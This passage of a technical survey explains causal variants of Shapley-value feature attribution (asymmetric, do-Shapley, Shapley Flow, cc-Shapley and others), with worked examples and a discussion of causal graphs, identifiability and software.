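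Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) object in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that causal Shapley values ignore which causal path was active in a particular case. They imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without looking at her score, so the explanation should be her gender. Suppose half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and gender and credit are independent. The bank approves only the men with good credit, who make up a quarter of applicants. Fixing Alice's gender, her credit, or both lowers the approval rate to zero, so gender and credit each get a causal Shapley value of −1/8.

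A bank that checked credit first would make the same decisions, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs could distinguish the two banks. Urbaniak and colleagues model the credit check as a separate variable. If Alice had been a man and still had not failed a credit check, she would have received the loan, which identifies gender as the cause. Their method averages over many choices of what to hold fixed, and it needs a causal model that can simulate such counterfactuals.

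### Adding causes before their effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* changes the orders instead of the value function. In place of a plain average over all orders π, it uses a weighted one:

φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) · [v(i and the features before it in π) − v(the features before i in π)]

The weights w(π) are nonnegative and sum to 1. To favour root causes, the analyst gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to the rest. The value function is the one from conditional removal. If education causes income, only the order with education first has nonzero weight, so education gets 8 points and income gets 7. If income causes education, education gets 0 and income gets 15. Rozenfeld used these same single-order attributions to show how conditional values combine opposite causal assumptions.

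An analyst can also reverse the rule and add effects before their causes to favour immediate causes over remote ones. If education causes income, this order gives education 0 and income 15.

The weighted average satisfies three of the four Shapley axioms, but not symmetry, which requires equal credit for features that contribute equally to every coalition. *Asymmetric Shapley values* argues that this requirement hides known causal relationships. In the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, whose two binary inputs are always equal, the conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each when both inputs are 1. If X₂ determines X₁, the asymmetric values are 1/2 for X₂ and 0 for X₁. This identifies the root cause, but it would badly mislead an engineer, because the model uses only X₁.

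The method works with very little causal knowledge. In an experiment with a neural network that predicted income from US census data, the researchers specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. The method attributed roughly 3% of the model's accuracy to sex.

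However, conditional removal measures association, so the method can credit a feature that has no effect. If a hidden common cause links education and income, neither feature has to come first, and the asymmetric values are 4 and 11, the same as the conditional ones. Heskes and colleagues object that setting education would not change income in this case. They recommend causal values, which an analyst can calculate with all orders or only the causal ones. They think the causal orders may suit events with a clear sequence in time, since people tend to blame the first event in a chain.

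They also show that asymmetric values can change abruptly when an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The inputs are independent, each is 1 half of the time, and the output being explained is 1. Knowing only one input leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the feature that comes second gets the remaining 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from X₁ to X₂, the asymmetric values jump to 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. Causal Shapley values averaged over all orders stay at 1/4, so they are less sensitive to mistakes about weak arrows.

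Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, also criticise the loss of symmetry. They relate the attributions to reductions in variance and present several cases where the results are counter-intuitive and, in their view, arguably wrong for finding root causes.

### Attributing the real outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply causal Shapley values to outcomes in the world. Their example is a video streaming company that wants to know how discounts, sales calls, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping customers. The company can't run a program to find out how customers would respond to a different discount, because the outcome comes from the customers' own decisions. The value function, for a real outcome Y, is

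v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Jung and colleagues call the resulting attributions do-Shapley values. If Y is the output of a known model, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values.

In the credit-scoring example, Y is repayment. Suppose repayment, on a scale with an average of 0, equals the second lender's formula, 5·X₁ + 10·X₂, plus unrelated noise. If education causes income, the do-Shapley values for repayment are 9 for education and 11 for income. For the first lender's score, they are 4 for education and 11 for income, so that score understates how much education matters for repayment.

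Jung and colleagues justify the method with four axioms:

- **Perfect assignment:** The contributions add up to the expected outcome when all the variables are set to their actual values, measured from the average outcome.
- **Causal irrelevance:** A variable gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other variables the analyst also sets.
- **Causal symmetry:** Two variables get equal contributions if setting either one always has the same effect on Y.
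- **Causal approximation:** For any set S, the contributions of its members add up to approximately E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. More precisely, the contributions minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors over all sets.

They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. Unlike Shapley's own axioms, these also determine the value function, because they already include the do-operator. The theorem therefore supports using do-Shapley values to learn about interventions on the features, but it gives no reason to ask about interventions rather than something else.

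### Giving credit to arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) argue in *Shapley Flow* that any method that credits only features loses information. Their example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season influences rain and sprinkler use, which make the pavement wet, but the model's output depends directly only on the sprinkler and the wetness, so marginal values give the season no credit. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit, even though drying the pavement would change the prediction. Causal values divide the credit, so the season gets less simply because features it influences are also included.

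Shapley Flow gives the credit to the arrows of the graph instead. It compares the case being explained with a background case, such as an average applicant. Each arrow carries a value from one variable to the next. All arrows start with background values, and the method switches them to the actual values one at a time. An arrow's credit is the average change in the output when it switches, taken over the permitted sequences of switches.

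The relations in the graph have to be deterministic. If education causes income, we can write income as 0.8·X₁ + U, where U stands for all the other causes of income. The applicant's income of 1.5 is then 0.8 from education and 0.7 from other causes. Compared with an average applicant, the credits are:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Education → income | 8 |
| Other causes → income | 7 |
| Income → score | 15 |
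| Education → score | 0 |

Any cut between the starting variables and the output must cross arrows with a total credit of 15. A cut just after the starting variables crosses the first, second and fourth arrows, which gives 8 + 7 + 0. A cut just before the score crosses the last two, which gives 15 + 0. Both cuts cross the arrow from education to the score, and the method requires that arrow to have the same credit in each. Wang and colleagues call this requirement boundary consistency and prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies it along with versions of the usual axioms for every possible cut.

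The cuts also clarify the dispute over removal rules. Marginal values (0 and 15 here) describe the cut just before the output, while asymmetric values describe the cut just after the starting variables. On this view, both can be correct because they describe different parts of the system.

The drawback is that the features' credits no longer add up to the total. A feature's credit is the sum over its outgoing arrows, which is 8 for education, 7 for the other causes and 15 for income, or 30 altogether. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* criticises this, and also objects that Shapley Flow treats features in the middle of the graph as if they only passed on what they received. Adding a variable such as U avoids the second problem, but gives some of the credit to an unrecorded cause.

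The paper's alternative is edge intervention, which sets the value carried by one arrow and leaves the other arrows from the same feature alone. For instance, income can respond to an education of 1 while the score formula still receives the usual mix of education levels. The method averages each arrow's contribution over all sequences in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature again gets the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows. In the example, the arrow from education to income gets 8, the arrow from income to the score gets 7, and the arrow from education to the score gets 0. Education therefore gets 8 and income gets 7, for a total of 15.

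These are also the asymmetric values, but the two methods differ when features interact. In the model that returns 1 if exactly one input is 1, suppose the graph has an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂. Edge intervention permits three sequences of arrows. In two of them, X₁'s arrow to the output comes before X₂'s, and in the third it comes after. X₁ gets 1/6 and X₂ gets 1/3, compared with 0 and 1/2 for asymmetric values. The cause can now get some of the credit for the interaction, which the paper describes as an important advantage. However, both features would get 1/4 if the analyst left out the zero-strength arrow, so edge intervention has a milder form of the same instability.

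The paper also argues that causal Shapley values should not be calculated by setting a feature while leaving its cause free. In the example, the calculation gives the applicant an income of 1.5 without the education that helped her earn it. But an intervention on income is meant to cut it off from its usual causes, as a lottery win would. The objection is stronger if the question is how much of the score originated with each feature.

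### Crediting each feature's own part

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) addresses that question. It gives the example of three trains, where a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. If B had left on time, C might have been on time too, so B has a large effect on C. But B may only have passed on A's delay. B's intrinsic contribution is the delay it added itself.

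The method writes every variable as a function of the random terms in the structural equations. Each term represents the part of a variable that its causes in the graph do not determine. The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the output's uncertainty among these terms. The value of a set S of terms is minus the uncertainty that remains once we know them. We can measure uncertainty by the variance or, for categorical outcomes, the entropy.

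If education causes income, education has a random term N₁ with variance 1. Income is 0.8·N₁ + N₂, where N₂ has variance 0.36, so the score is 8·N₁ + 10·N₂. Its variance is

8² · 1 + 10² · 0.36 = 64 + 36 = 100

Knowing N₁ removes 64 units of variance and knowing N₂ removes 36, in either order. Across all applicants, education therefore contributes 64% of the variance in scores and income 36%. For this applicant, N₁ = 1 contributes 8 points and N₂ = 0.7 contributes 7. If income causes education, all the variance comes from income.

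Janzing and colleagues give this a causal interpretation that doesn't require controlling the random terms. Someone could look at an applicant's education and then assign her an income drawn at random from the incomes of people with the same education. They call this a structure-preserving intervention because income still depends on education in the usual way, whereas an ordinary intervention would set income regardless of education.

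The attribution depends on which ancestors the graph includes. A lender who had never recorded education would attribute the whole variance to income. Janzing and colleagues accept this as part of what "intrinsic" means, and compare it to a reader who has seen only the final version of a document by three authors and might credit the last author with every section. But adding an exact copy of education between education and income doesn't change the attribution to the original features, because the copy has no random term of its own. Causal Shapley values would divide the credit between the original and the copy.

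The method also requires the equations that generate each variable, which the graph and data don't determine. Janzing and colleagues compare two processes with binary variables X and Y. In the first, Y is a coin flip. In the second, Y equals X if a coin lands heads and the opposite of X if it lands tails. Both produce the same data, with X and Y unrelated, but X contributes nothing to Y's one bit of uncertainty in the first process and half of it in the second. They defend this difference by comparing X to a message, the coin to a secret key, and Y to the encrypted text, which looks random without the key even though the message contributed to it. In practice, the analyst has to assume a form for the equations, for example that the random terms are additive.

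### Colliders and cc-Shapley

All of these methods measure effects of the features. But some useful features are effects of the outcome, as glucose is in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example. Neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes there, so both have do-Shapley values of zero. Conditional values give glucose credit for being informative, but they also give negative credit to a large breakfast, because glucose is a collider.

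Martin and Haufe assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that average carbohydrate intake is C = 60. For a patient with a glucose reading of 135 and C = 100, their equations give the following changes in the probability of diabetes, in percentage points:

| Order | Contribution of glucose | Contribution of breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| glucose, then breakfast | +21.9 | −36.6 |
| breakfast, then glucose | −14.7 | 0 |
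| average | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The glucose reading alone raises the probability from 15% to about 37%. Learning about the breakfast then lowers it to 0.3%. That inference about the patient is sound, but breakfast gets all of its negative credit from the ordering that conditions on glucose first.

cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", treats the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. It observes the first and sets the others. The contribution of feature j in the context S is

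E[Y | X_j = x_j, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and the method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. If a nurse sets a patient's glucose to 135 with an infusion, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, and breakfast tells us nothing about the disease. The −36.6 becomes 0, and so does the total for breakfast. Setting the breakfast and then observing glucose gives the same −14.7 as before, so glucose keeps its +3.6. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero whenever the graph implies that it is unrelated to Y.

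The values no longer add up to the change in probability. In this case they total +3.6, while the probability falls by 14.7 points. Martin and Haufe accept this mismatch in order to treat the feature under study differently from its context.

cc-Shapley values are not effects either, because the method only observes the feature under study. We can apply it to the credit score by adding Ŷ to the graph. If education causes income, education gets 4 and income 11. If income causes education, they get 4 and 15, although another degree would not change the score. Education keeps the 4 points because it is associated with income, and the method removes only the associations that come from conditioning on the context.

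In one test, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features each and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature as context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it often moved the coefficient far from its value without context, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. They inferred the causal graphs with an algorithm for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. The simulated data had these properties, so the test favoured the algorithm.

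Another simulation, which predicts diabetes from body mass index (BMI), glucose and average blood sugar, shows how a collider can reverse an association. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes in the simulated population, but its conditional Shapley values were negative because both blood measurements are colliders between BMI and the disease. The cc-Shapley values for a high BMI were positive.

The test on real data used measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, and the task was to predict the level of the protein PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA on its own. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Collider bias is a plausible explanation for the difference, because the graph connects the two proteins through several colliders. However, the true importance of PKC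 is unknown, and agreement with the simple association does not prove that the cc-Shapley values are right.

Martin and Haufe assume that the graph is correct and has no hidden common causes. They also point out that a variable in a causal graph must have the same meaning in every case, which typically isn't true of the pixels in an image.

### The methods compared

The results in the last column assume that education causes income.

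| Method | Question answered | Causal knowledge needed | Result for education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | How does the expected output change when we set each feature, averaged over all orders? | An order of feature groups, and the source of the dependence within each group | 4 and 11 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | What does each feature add to the information in its causes? | Any known part of the causal order | 8 and 7 |
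| Do-Shapley | How does the expected real outcome change when we set each feature, averaged over all orders? | A graph that includes the outcome and any hidden common causes | 4 and 11 for the score, 9 and 11 for repayment |
| Shapley Flow | How much of the difference from a background case passes along each arrow? | A full graph with deterministic relations | Education → income 8, other causes → income 7, income → score 15 |
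| Edge intervention | How much of the output comes from each feature, apart from what it inherits? | A full graph of the features | 8 and 7 |
| Intrinsic causal contribution | How much of the variation in the output originates with each feature? | A full graph and its structural equations | 64% and 36% of the variance |
| cc-Shapley | How informative is each feature when we set the others? | A full graph that includes the outcome | 4 and 11 |

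## Obtaining the graph and estimating the values

So far, the causal attributions for education and income have relied on an assumed arrow between them. With real data, an analyst has to justify each arrow, check that the data can determine its effect, and then estimate v(S) for many sets of features.

### Where a graph comes from

One way to obtain the graph is to have an expert draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, because it rules out a direct effect. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) used common sense to draw a graph for ten features in a diabetes dataset. Their graph has no path from smoking to diabetes, so smoking's do-Shapley value is zero regardless of the data. Many doctors consider smoking a risk factor for diabetes and would draw a different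 graph. Parafita and colleagues present the example only as an illustration. Martin and Haufe say the usual assumption that the random terms are unrelated, which excludes hidden common causes, is typically an oversimplification.

A partial order of groups requires less knowledge. For the bicycle rental data, Bucur (2025) puts the time trend first, then two variables for the season, then temperature, apparent temperature, wind speed and humidity. This order assumes that the weather does not influence the season and that no hidden common cause links variables in different groups. Asymmetric Shapley values can use even less. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that an analyst who knows of only one root cause can put it first and average over all orders of the other features.

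Causal discovery infers the graph's arrows from data. The widely used PC algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are independent once some set of other variables is held constant, then uses colliders to direct some of the remaining connections. Others may stay undirected. For example, if the data contain only education and income, PC can detect that they are connected but cannot determine which causes the other.

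Other algorithms can determine the directions of more arrows by making assumptions about the equations. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) uses one that assumes nonlinear effects with additive noise. It also assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback between variables and no selection bias, which arises when a case's chance of being in the data depends on its values. The paper uses the learned graph to create more realistic artificial cases for LIME, in which, for example, a loan applicant's education changes with age. The explanations became more stable and matched the model better, but this does not show that the arrows were right, because a graph with some arrows reversed can generate equally realistic cases. Discovery is also limited to recorded variables, and macro-level features are usually not recorded.

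### How a wrong arrow changes an attribution

An error in the graph affects the attributions by changing the distribution of the dropped features. In the credit-scoring example, if education causes income but the analyst leaves out that arrow, education's 4 points are attributed to income.

A reversed arrow can change which feature ranks first. Urbaniak and colleagues consider a chain X → M → Y and a model that predicts M from X and Y, with the output 0.5X + 0.5Y. All three variables have a mean of 0.5, and X = Y = 1 in the case being explained. With the correct graph, setting X also changes Y, but setting Y leaves X alone. The last row of this table shows what happens if an analyst assumes that Y causes X:

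| Assumed direction | v({X}) | v({Y}) | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X influences Y (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Y influences X (wrong) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

*Causal Integrated Gradients* tested larger errors in the graph with its own gradient-based method. It removed, added or reversed 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows in two simulated systems, one of them a network of genes. Removing or reversing arrows made the attributions worse. Adding arrows did little harm, probably because a model refitted to the data gives an irrelevant arrow almost no strength.

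An extra arrow between correlated features is more dangerous. If education and income are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, but the analyst draws an arrow from education to income, the fitted arrow will have a strength of 0.8 and education will get 4 points when it should get none.

### Whether the data determine the effect

Even a correct graph may not be enough to compute E[Ŷ | do(x_S)]. This quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded data determine its value, whatever the equations are. It is identifiable when there are no hidden common causes and every combination of feature values can occur. If there are hidden common causes, the ID algorithm can decide whether it is identifiable for a given S.

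Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, give an example of an effect that is not identifiable. X may influence Y, and a hidden variable U influences both. Two different processes fit this graph:

- X = U and Y = X − U + noise
- X = U and Y = noise

In the recorded data, X and U are always equal, so Y consists only of noise and the two processes look the same. But setting X to 2 raises the expected value of Y to 2 in the first process and leaves it at 0 in the second.

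A model's output can't share a hidden common cause with its inputs in this way, because the recorded inputs determine the output completely. But two inputs can share one. Suppose education influences income, and parental wealth, which the lender has not recorded, influences both. The data then don't show how much of their 0.8 correlation is an effect of education, so v({education}) could be 8, 0 or another number.

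A recorded mediator can solve this. Suppose that education affects income only through occupation, and that parental wealth affects occupation only through education:

education → occupation → income, with parental wealth → education and parental wealth → income

Wealth doesn't distort the relation between education and occupation, so a regression can estimate the effect of education on occupation. A second regression can estimate the effect of occupation on income while holding education constant, which blocks the path through wealth. If one unit of education raises occupation (measured on some scale) by 0.5, and one unit of occupation raises income by 0.6, then one unit of education raises income by 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3. Setting the applicant's education to 1 therefore gives an expected score of 3, although nobody has measured parental wealth.

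Jung and colleagues show that the do-Shapley values for graphs like these are identifiable if no chain of hidden common causes connects a feature to one of its direct effects. The condition holds when the graph includes occupation, because education and income share a hidden cause but education affects income only indirectly. It fails when the graph omits occupation, because income is then a direct effect of education.

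Their condition is quick to check but stricter than necessary. Witter and colleagues prove that the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of each single feature is identifiable. With 20 features, an analyst can therefore run the ID algorithm 20 times instead of checking more than a million sets.

An analyst may still be able to calculate bounds for an effect that is not identifiable. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) does this with two instruments, which are variables that influence X and can affect Y only through X. With the correct graph, the widest bounds on the effect were 0.01 and 0.41. Wrongly adding an arrow from one instrument to Y widened them to −0.23 and 0.59, and adding arrows from both widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider bounds still contained the correct ones, but no longer showed that the effect was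 positive.

### One causal model for every set

Identifiability guarantees that a formula exists for each set S, but the formula can differ from one set to another. In an example from Parafita and colleagues, age influences education and seniority, education influences seniority, and education and seniority determine salary. Estimating the effect of education requires adjusting for age, estimating the effect of seniority requires adjusting for education, and estimating the effect of age requires no adjustment.

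Jung and colleagues estimate v(S) from such formulas. Their most robust estimator combines models of the outcome with models of the probabilities of feature values, and approaches the right answer if either kind is correct. In tests on three simulated graphs with three features each, its feature rankings had correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true rankings, compared with −0.74 to 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. But fitting separate models for every set becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

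Parafita and colleagues instead fit one structural causal model and use it for every set. They call the approach "estimand-agnostic" because it doesn't need the formula, or estimand, for each effect. It has three steps:

1. Give each feature an equation containing its direct causes and a random term. Add a random variable for each hidden common cause.
2. Train the equations until the model reproduces the distribution of the recorded data.
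3. To estimate v(S), fix the features in S, draw the others in causal order, run f on the completed cases and average the outputs.

The analyst can choose almost any distribution for the hidden variables. If v(S) is identifiable, every model that has the right graph and reproduces the data gives the same value. If it isn't, the fitted model still returns a value, but another model that fits equally well may return a different one, so the analyst has to check identifiability separately.

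Parafita and colleagues tested several kinds of causal model on 30 simulated datasets with five features. Models that matched the data better gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a linear model did poorly. The conclusions were the same when they hid a common cause of two features. In a simulation with 100 features and linear relationships, training took 16 seconds. Explaining one case using 1,000 random feature orders took 21 minutes, and the average error was 0.00027.

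These tests used the correct graph, and Parafita and colleagues say their method is sensitive to a wrong one. Errors in one equation can also carry over to features further down the graph. Unlike the estimator of Jung and colleagues, their method has no guarantee that one good model can compensate for a bad one.

The same procedure can explain a real outcome Y, with a fitted equation for Y in place of f. The feature attributions then add up to the difference between the expected outcome for a case and the average outcome. The actual outcome may differ from the expected one, and if the noise in Y is additive and no hidden cause influences Y, that difference is the contribution of the noise. In hourly data on bicycle rentals, noise was more important than any feature except the hour of the day.

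### Sets that amount to the same intervention

Some sets of features always have the same value as each other. If education affects the score only through income, then setting education as well as income changes nothing, so v({education, income}) = v({income}) = 15. The four sets in the example therefore need only three values: 0 for the empty set, 8 for education, and 15 for the other two sets.

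Witter and colleagues use this to calculate exact do-Shapley values. Their algorithm finds each group of equivalent sets, evaluates v once per group and works out the weight of each group in the Shapley formula. In the example, this gives

education: ½ · 8 + 0 · 15 − ½ · 0 = 4

income: 1 · 15 − ½ · 8 − ½ · 0 = 11

The running time is proportional to the number of groups, which depends on the graph. In a chain of 20 features, only the last feature the analyst sets matters, so 21 values are enough. If every feature has its own arrow to the output, no two sets are equivalent and all 1,048,576 values are needed.

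That worst case is common when the target is Ŷ, because a trained model usually uses all of its inputs. Parafita and colleagues used equivalent sets to speed up their calculations, but acknowledge that this doesn't help when every feature is a direct cause of the target. It helps more when the target is a real outcome, or when the graph includes features that affect the model's inputs but are not inputs themselves.

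Witter and colleagues tested the algorithm on 156 real datasets, all small enough to calculate every v(S) as a check. They learned a graph from each dataset, fitted a causal model and treated it as the true model. The number of distinct values of v(S) was often far below 2ᵈ for d features. Once the algorithm could evaluate every distinct value, its error fell to rounding error. Standard sampling methods still had errors after twice as many evaluations. These tests confirm that the algorithm calculates the values correctly for a given graph, but they do not test whether the learned graphs were right.

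### *Causal SHAP*

*Causal SHAP* combines discovery and attribution in one procedure. It uses the PC algorithm to learn a graph that includes the real outcome Y. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow, allowing for the different directions that PC left open. Multiplying the strengths along each path from feature i to Y, and adding up the paths, gives the feature's total effect Wᵢ. The method then multiplies the feature's causal Shapley value by

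γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ |Wⱼ|

and finally rescales all the values so that they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

One test used simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer. They also increase coffee drinking, which does not affect the risk.

| Feature | Reference | *Causal SHAP* | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | – | 0 | 1.95 |

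*Causal SHAP* came closest to the reference values, but those come from applying ordinary SHAP to the features without coffee, so they can't show whether the full model used coffee. It may well have, since coffee drinking carries information about smoking and stress. If so, Kernel SHAP's attribution to coffee was correct.

The other tests used data on irritable bowel syndrome (31 features) and colorectal cancer (21 features). The researchers added features in order of importance and measured how well a model predicted the diagnosis. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, *Causal SHAP* scored 0.859 for bowel syndrome and 0.627 for colorectal cancer, while the best alternatives scored 0.859 and 0.626. The results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these tests show no clear advantage. Explaining all the bowel syndrome cases took about six minutes, including less than a second to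 learn the graph.

The final attributions no longer describe f. The weight γᵢ depends on effects on the real outcome, so a feature with no path to Y gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily, and the rescaling shifts its attribution to other features. Rescaling can also reverse signs. For example, suppose f = X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and have estimated effects on Y of 3 and 1, so γ₁ = 0.75 and γ₂ = 0.25.

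| Case (x₁, x₂) | Causal Shapley values | After weighting | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, −2) | 1 and −2 | 0.75 and −0.5 | −3 and 2 |

In the second case, X₁ raises the output by 1 but gets −3, whereas it would get 0 if the model ignored it. This contradicts the paper's claim that the rescaled values keep SHAP's consistency property, under which a feature should not get a lower value in a model to which it contributes more.

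Causal Shapley values are computed from the model, so they describe effects on its prediction Ŷ, not on Y. An analyst interested in both should report the causal Shapley values and the estimated effects on Y separately.

### Choices and software

An analyst can make the practical choices in this order:

1. Decide whether the question requires a graph. If it is about setting the program's inputs, marginal removal is enough. Otherwise, decide whether the target is Ŷ or Y.
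2. Write down the causal order and any suspected hidden common causes before seeing the attributions, so that the results don't influence the graph. If causal discovery suggests an arrow, ask an expert whether its direction makes sense.
3. Remove features with no path to the target, since their do-Shapley values are zero.
4. Check that the effect of each remaining feature is identifiable. If one is not, look for a recorded mediator or an instrument, report bounds, or combine the features involved into one. For example, the joint contribution of education and income is 15 points whatever links them.
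5. Estimate the values under every plausible graph, and report all the results if they differ.

For tabular data and a partial causal order, the easiest option is probably the *shapr* package for R and Python. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide that Olsen updated in January 2026 for version 1.0.8, documents the relevant functions. The user lists groups of features in causal order and states for each group whether a hidden common cause explains the dependence among its features. The package has no setting for a hidden common cause that links two different groups.

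According to *shapr*, asymmetric values work with all of the package's estimation methods, but causal values work only with those that simulate the dropped features. Asymmetric values also need fewer calculations because they use only the sets of features that respect the causal order. In the bicycle example, with groups of one, two and four features, that is 20 of the 128 sets. Another R package, shapFlex, partially implements asymmetric values, but by 2025 its developers had not maintained it for five years.

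Given a full graph, DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, can check whether an effect is identifiable, fit an equation for each variable and simulate interventions. An analyst can average f over the simulated cases to obtain v(S). The library can also calculate intrinsic causal contributions. Its fitted models assume independent random terms, so they don't suit graphs with hidden common causes. Parafita and colleagues have released experiment code that can handle such graphs, and they call for an open-source library that would let analysts switch easily between kinds of causal model.

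## Choosing the features: pixels, groups or macro-level properties

Every method so far divides credit among a given list of features. A lender's formula comes with such a list, but someone explaining an image classifier has to choose one. The list could contain single pixels, groups of pixels, or macro-level features such as wing shape. This choice affects the attributions, and for some lists it isn't clear what changing one feature would mean.

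### What single inputs leave out

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if most of the 101 pixels in a patch of sky are dark, and 0 otherwise. In the image we want to explain, all 101 are dark, and we remove a pixel by making it light. Lightening any one pixel doesn't change the output, just as changing one background pixel rarely affects a bird classifier. Each pixel still gets a Shapley value of 1/101, because the pixels are interchangeable and their values must sum to 1. But a list of 101 equal attributions doesn't show that the classifier responds to the darkness of the patch as a whole.

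People usually read pixel attributions as a map of the influential pixels. Sani and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to make these maps for two neural networks, one that classified birds and one that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The maps highlighted areas of the bird's body or large parts of the lung. If a map highlights a wing, the network may be responding to the wing's shape, its pattern or something else about it. Shape and pattern depend on the same pixels, so dividing credit among pixels cannot separate them. The X-ray maps have the same problem because fluid and trapped air can affect the same region of the chest.

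A map can still show whether a classifier responds to the bird or to the background. Sani and colleagues consider responding to the bird a reasonable minimum requirement, but think that knowing a classifier meets it gives little insight into how the classifier works.

### Grouping inputs

Grouping reduces the number of features. LIME, for example, usually divides an image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. To calculate a grouped Shapley value, the analyst treats each group as one player and keeps or drops its members together.

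A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' separate values. Take f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), and suppose that removing a feature sets it to 0. The output is 1 only when all three features are present, so in each order, the feature added last gets all the credit.

| Players | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| three separate features | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ merged | 1/2 together | – | 1/2 |

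The separate values of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2/3, but as a group they get 1/2. Merging them also raises the value of x₃ from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither x₃ nor the model has changed. The sum and the group's value can differ only if an interaction involves at least two members of the group and at least one feature outside it. For f = x₁·x₂ + x₃, both equal 1.

Grouping features is the better choice when they can't vary separately. Many models receive a category such as occupation as a set of yes/no columns, one for each possible value. If an analyst removes these columns one at a time, some of the resulting artificial records will have two occupations or none. Adding up the columns' attributions doesn't fix this. Treating occupation as one feature avoids the problem, because every record then has exactly one occupation. But grouping pixels doesn't separate wing shape from wing pattern, since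 a super-pixel on the wing contains both.

### Finding sets that determine the output

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, point out a dilemma for grouped Shapley values. The attributions always have to add up to the same total. So either a group gets exactly the sum of its members' values, or the values of features outside the group change. They consider both undesirable, and propose a score for sets of features that doesn't have to add up:

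score(C) = 1 − log P(Ŷ = y | do(X_C = x_C)) / log P(Ŷ = y)

Here y is the actual output and C is a set of features. The score is 1 if fixing the features in C guarantees y, 0 if it leaves the probability of y unchanged, and negative if it makes y less likely.

The paper's example is a system that fails only if two independent components both fail. The first fails 10% of the time and the second 80%, so the system fails 8% of the time.

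| What happened | First component | Second component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components failed, and so did the system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Neither component failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first failed, and the system worked | −18.3 | 1 | 1 |

When both components fail, the rarer failure gets the higher score because it raises the probability of a system failure from 8% to 80%. When neither fails, each working component is enough to keep the system running, so each scores 1. Shapley values for the probability that the system works would instead give each component 4 points, half of the 8-point difference from the average.

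ICECREAM searches for the smallest sets of features whose score reaches a threshold close to 1. Oesterle and colleagues applied it to a random forest that rated 1,000 German loan applications using 21 features. For 426 applications, it found a set of at most four features that practically determined the rating. One applicant's high-risk rating hardly changed when the researchers fixed age group, housing and job status and randomised the other 18 features. SHAP's top three features for the same applicant were the purpose of the credit, housing and personal status. On average, fixing the features with the highest SHAP values kept ratings about as stable as fixing ICECREAM's sets, but ICECREAM also shows how many features are enough.

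The score works only for outputs with separate categories, and the search takes a lot of computation if no small set of features determines the output. The score also requires a list of features chosen in advance.

### How the encoding of a feature changes its attribution

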